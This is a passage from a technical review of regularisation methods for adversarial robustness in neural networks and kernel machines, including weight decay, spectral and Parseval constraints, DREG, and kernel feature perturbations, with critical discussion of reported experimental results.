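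The small network did better on corruptions that adversarial training had not covered. With 26% of the pixel values swapped at random, it classified 63.1% of images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the adversarially trained network and 15.4% for an ordinary WideResNet. The two defended networks were nearly equal against JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels. When JSMA could change at most 1% of the pixel values, it succeeded in 26.9% of attempts on the small network and 28.4% on the adversarially trained one.

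Under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the adversarially trained network was more accurate up to a radius of about 40/255, and the small network was more accurate at larger radii. This is weak evidence for weight decay, because the small network's accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at 16/255. The attack also took 20 steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel at most 40/255 from its random starting value and could not make full use of larger radii.

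A more serious problem is that the two networks also differ in size, depth and normalisation. The small network without weight decay is a better control. For perturbations below 16/255, its accuracy under PGD was usually only 3 to 6 points lower than with weight decay. Galloway and colleagues have good evidence that adversarial training for one norm can leave other weaknesses, but they lack good evidence for their conclusion that weight decay is the sounder method overall.

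Weight decay matters more in adversarial training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed 21 earlier methods, which used three different decay coefficients between them. They then trained the same WideResNet with PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, changing only the coefficient.

| Weight decay | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
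| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose by almost six points. Pang and colleagues point out that a difference of that size could hide the benefit of a new defence or be mistaken for it. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, also gained about three points when they raised the coefficient from 0.0002 to 0.0005.

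Networks trained with less decay learned faster at first, but their robust accuracy began to show overfitting earlier. The table uses the epoch with the best PGD accuracy for each network, so overfitting late in training does not explain the whole gap. More decay does not always help. For several activation functions other than ReLU, Pang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00005 because 0.0005 gave much worse results.

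These WideResNets use batch normalisation throughout, so the product bound cannot explain the improvement. Cross-sections of the decision boundary suggest that stronger weight decay widened the margins around the images. The cause could be the change in the effective learning rate, the decay of the remaining layers or something else, and the experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

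### Constraining each layer

Weight decay shrinks every singular value of a weight matrix, although only the largest appears in the product bound. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (Yoshida and Miyato, 2017) penalises the largest directly. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, a gradient step of 0.1 on half the squared Frobenius norm changes the entries to 2.7 and 0.9. The same step on half the squared spectral norm also reduces the 3 to 2.7, but it does not change the 1, which corresponds to the less sensitive direction.

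Yoshida and Miyato wanted to reduce sensitivity to input perturbations in order to improve accuracy on new data. On several datasets, their networks generalised better than those trained with the other methods they tried. Better generalisation does not imply robustness to attacks, as the dropout results for the Jacobian penalty illustrate.

*Parseval Networks* (2017) goes further and keeps the weight matrices close to tight frames, which extend orthogonal matrices to non-square shapes. All their nonzero singular values are near 1. One way to maintain this is to follow each gradient step with

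$$W\leftarrow(1+\tau)W-\tau\,WW^\top W,$$

which changes a singular value $s$ to $(1+\tau)s-\tau s^3$. With $\tau=½$, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 0.94 and then 0.99.

Layers that combine several signals also need a constraint. A residual connection, for example, can double a perturbation even if the layer itself doesn't stretch any vector. Averaging the layer's input and output instead of adding them prevents this doubling. If no layer can stretch a vector, the product bound is at most 1 at any depth.

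According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Parseval networks had competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Street View House Numbers, and resisted adversarial examples better than ordinary networks. Galloway and colleagues object that the tests used only weak one-step attacks, so these results may overstate the protection.

A network can also have a Lipschitz constraint on everything except its final classifier. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a network that maps each image to a vector, called an embedding. The classifier chooses the class of the nearest prototype, a learned example vector. If no perturbation of the embedding smaller than $\varepsilon$ changes the decision, and the network stretches differences near the image by at most $K$, then no input perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon/K$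 changes the decision. For example, if $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and $K = 2$, no input perturbation smaller than 0.3 changes the decision.

To enforce the factor $K$, they add Gaussian noise to training images and penalise the network whenever the embedding moves more than $K$ times as far as the image. On MNIST, the model had 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.20, where all the unconstrained models lost nearly all their accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept about 89% at the larger radius of 0.3.

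Khan and colleagues describe this robustness as empirical rather than certified, because random noise may miss the worst direction. In 784 dimensions, a network that stretches one direction by a factor of 28 and does not respond to the others typically stretches a random perturbation by a factor of only about 1, so the sampled penalty would be small.

### Weight decay scaled by the activation slopes

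Spectral methods look only at the weights and ignore which units are on. *DREG* penalises each squared weight in proportion to the squared slope of the activation function it feeds into:

$$R(x)=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^L\sum_i\varphi'(z_{\ell i})^2\,\|W_{\ell i}\|_2^2.$$

Here $z_{\ell i}$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $\ell$, $\varphi$ is the activation function and $W_{\ell i}$ is the unit's row of weights. Training averages $R(x)$ over the batch. With a single layer of sigmoid units, the formula reduces to the contractive autoencoder's penalty.

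When every slope is 1, as in a linear network, $R$ is ordinary weight decay. In a ReLU network, the slopes are 1 or 0, so a unit that is on for 30% of the examples receives 30% of the full decay. With smooth activations, training can also lower a unit's penalty by moving its input to a flat part of the curve. The slope of tanh is 1 at $z=0$ but 0.07 at $z=2$, where the squared slope is 0.005.

The sum also has a meaning for the whole network. If it includes the output layer, with a slope of 1, the argument that bounded the Jacobian by the weights gives

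$$\|J(x)\|_2\le R(x)^{L/2}.$$

For ReLU networks, this bound is never larger than the weight decay bound, because inactive units contribute nothing to it. But it holds only at $x$, so minimising the penalty on training examples does not control the network elsewhere.

*DREG* reports 960 training runs on small fully connected networks, covering eight datasets, four activation functions and six regularisation choices. Average test accuracy was 76.7% with the penalty, 76.4% with weight decay, 76.4% with spectral normalisation (dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm) and 76.3% with no regularisation. The penalty's advantage over weight decay was statistically significant ($p=0.031$), but its advantage over spectral normalisation was not.

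The claim that layer-wise penalties make models more robust to noise is less well supported. It rests on the difference in average accuracy between clean and noisy datasets, and several of the noisy datasets are not corrupted versions of the clean ones. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks.

*Layer-Wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (Martnishn and Anderson, 2026) describes an earlier version of the penalty, which uses the Jacobian from the original input to each layer instead of each layer's own slopes. Martnishn and Anderson measured input gradients in digit classifiers with hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU units.

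| Training | Test accuracy | Average input gradient | Largest input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.33% | 0.169 | 5.30 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 96.35% | 0.170 | 5.28 |
| Layer-wise Jacobian penalty | 96.05% | 0.122 | 2.76 |
| Spectral normalisation | 94.70% | 0.114 | 1.08 |

Spectral normalisation cut the largest gradient by a factor of five but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. The input-gradient penalty had almost no effect, so its weight was probably much too small for a fair comparison. Martnishn and Anderson also derive a Lipschitz bound for their networks, but it requires the layers' slopes to be bounded at every input, and their preferred networks use cubic activations, whose slopes grow without limit away from the training data.

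### Function norms in kernel methods

Kernel methods have a much more direct link between a norm penalty and the input gradient. A kernel machine is a linear model on features $\Phi(x)$, and its function norm $\|f\|$ is the length of its weight vector in feature space. Kernel ridge regression minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2,$$

which is weight decay on the feature weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

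$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\,\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|.$$

For the Gaussian kernel $k(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}$ of width $\sigma$,

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi(x')\|^2=2-2k(x,x')\le\frac{\|x-x'\|_2^2}{\sigma^2},$$

because $1-e^{-t}\le t$. The input gradient is therefore at most $\|f\|/\sigma$ in length at every input, not just at the training examples.

For a function with a single bump, $f(x)=k(x,0)$, the norm is 1 and the steepest slope is $0.61/\sigma$, so the bound is fairly tight. It becomes looser when the function has many bumps. Fitting targets of 1 and −1 at 10,000 widely separated inputs requires a function of norm 100, but its steepest slope is still about $0.61/\sigma$, so the bound is more than 160 times the steepest slope.

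The guarantee also depends on the kernel. The Laplacian kernel, $e^{-\|x-x'\|_2/\sigma}$, has a sharp peak where its two inputs are equal. With $\sigma=1$, moving an input by 0.01 moves its Gaussian features by 0.01 but its Laplacian features by 0.14. The ratio of Laplacian feature movement to input movement grows without limit as the input movement shrinks, so the Laplacian function norm does not bound the gradient.

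Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, extended this view to deep networks by treating a network as a member of a kernel's function space. The network's norm in that space cannot be computed exactly, but it can be bounded. If the kernel's feature map never increases the distance between two inputs, the norm is at least as large as the network's steepest slope, and at least as large as the change in output from any perturbation divided by the perturbation's length. Gradient penalties and adversarial training therefore reduce lower bounds on the norm, while spectral penalties reduce an upper bound. They suggested combining the two kinds of penalty, because a small lower bound does not rule out a large norm.

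### Perturbing features instead of inputs

Adversarial training of a kernel machine is hard when the opponent perturbs the inputs, because $f(x+\delta)$ is a nonlinear function of $\delta$. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the opponent perturb the features instead. The model is linear in these, so the formula from linear regression applies:

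$$\max_{\|d\|\le\rho}\big(y-\langle f,\Phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\rho\|f\|\big)^2.$$

The same reweighted ridge regressions solve this problem, now with a kernel.

This worst case is an upper bound on the damage from every input perturbation that moves the features by at most $\rho$. For the Gaussian kernel, these are the perturbations of length at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{2}{2-\rho^2}}.$$

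At $\rho=0.1$ this is $0.10\sigma$. (The table of kernels that Ribeiro and colleagues give omits the square on $\rho$, which would wrongly give $0.32\sigma$.)

Most feature perturbations do not correspond to any input, so the method can be overly cautious. Every feature vector of the Gaussian kernel has length 1, so at $\rho=1$ the opponent can erase the features, and the best function is zero whatever the data. Input perturbations that move the features by at most 1 have lengths up to $1.18\sigma$, and the inputs may still be informative after perturbations of that size.

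As in the linear case, the user can choose the radius without knowing the noise level. Let the noise have standard deviation $s$ and the true function have norm $B$. With a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, the guaranteed error at the training inputs is, for large samples, proportional to $sB/\sqrt m$. For kernel ridge regression with a penalty weight also chosen without knowing the noise level, the guaranteed error is proportional to $(s^2+B^2)/\sqrt m$. For $s=0.1$ and $B=10$, the numerators are 1 and about 100. Kernel ridge regression can also achieve the $sB/\sqrt m$ rate, but only with a penalty weight that depends on $s/B$.

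Ribeiro and colleagues tested robustness on the Abalone dataset, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance the model explains. A negative value means the model predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack of 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
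| Feature perturbations, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| $\ell_2$ input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| $\ell_\infty$ input perturbations | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

With the default radius, training on feature perturbations gave much more protection than kernel ridge regression, with no loss of clean accuracy. It also beat training on input perturbations, even though the attacks changed the inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that training on feature perturbations is easier to optimise. That seems likely, since training on input perturbations barely improved on kernel ridge regression, even against the kind of attack used in training. Input-perturbation training was therefore a weak baseline, and a better optimiser might change the ranking.

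### Kernel machines and neural networks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reported that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks even without adversarial training. Their main tests used three sets of small greyscale images: clothing, handwritten digits and Japanese characters. One of the most striking results was on the Japanese characters under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 40/255.

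| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, logistic loss | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network, adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel, support vector machine | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel, ridge regression | 12.5% |

In the corresponding clothing experiment, Yadav and colleagues trained the networks at only 8/255, so an attack of 40/255 would be far outside the range that adversarial training covers. The advantage also depends on the loss. Kernel ridge regression, which penalises the function norm explicitly, did worst here. They tuned the logistic model's kernel width and learning rate but not a ridge penalty, and the logistic model was often among the least accurate on clean images.

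They checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs alone. For the exact kernel machines, SPSA was weaker than PGD, as expected without masking. But a model that approximated the Laplacian kernel with random features had severely masked gradients. On the Japanese characters at 8/255, its accuracy was 84.6% under PGD and 30.1% under SPSA. The white-box tests used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so stronger tests might lower some of the other figures.

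Yadav and colleagues varied the ridge penalty in Laplacian kernel ridge regression while keeping the kernel width fixed. Small and moderate penalties had surprisingly little effect on robustness. Large penalties improved robustness to strong attacks on the three greyscale datasets but reduced clean accuracy, and they gave no consistent benefit on the house-number dataset.

The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, whose entries are $k(x_i,x_j)$ for all pairs of training examples, may explain why. If the ridge weight is far below the smallest eigenvalue, the function still passes almost exactly through the training targets. If the weight is far above the largest eigenvalue, the coefficient of each example is approximately its target divided by the ridge weight, so increasing the weight further shrinks the function norm without changing any decision. The penalty substantially changes the shape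 of the function only between these extremes.

Narrower Laplacian kernels were generally more robust, and on three of four datasets, kernels that produce smoother functions were less robust. The bound $\|f\|/\sigma$ does not predict either result. It cannot rank models with different kernels, because the function norm changes with the kernel and the bound ignores the margins between the scores.

Yadav and colleagues also trained kernel machines adversarially, using a first-order approximation to input perturbations. For two classes and an $\ell_\infty$ attack, they add $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x_i)\|_1$ to the logistic loss of each example. The usual gradient penalty multiplies this term by the slope of the loss. Replacing the slope with its maximum, 1, keeps the problem convex because $\nabla f$ is linear in the feature weights. The solution combines kernels centred on the training examples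 with the derivatives of those kernels. The penalty made the Gaussian logistic model even more robust.

The advantage of kernels was smaller or absent on other data. In tests on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernels beat a fully connected network on four pairs, by up to four points. But a small convolutional network was about as robust as the kernels under $\ell_2$ attacks and more robust under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The next table shows accuracy on three tabular datasets under the smallest attack, which had to produce valid records. A recursive feature machine is a kernel machine that also learns to weight its inputs.

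| Dataset | Fully connected network | Kernel ridge | Recursive feature machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 42.0% | 31.1% | 63.5% |
| Bank marketing | 84.3% | 85.7% | 75.0% |
| Adult income | 64.2% | 51.2% | 38.0% |

Neither of the two kernel methods was reliably more robust than the network on tabular data. Yadav and colleagues describe the income data as the only dataset where kernel machines were less robust, but each method was also less robust than the network on one of the other datasets.
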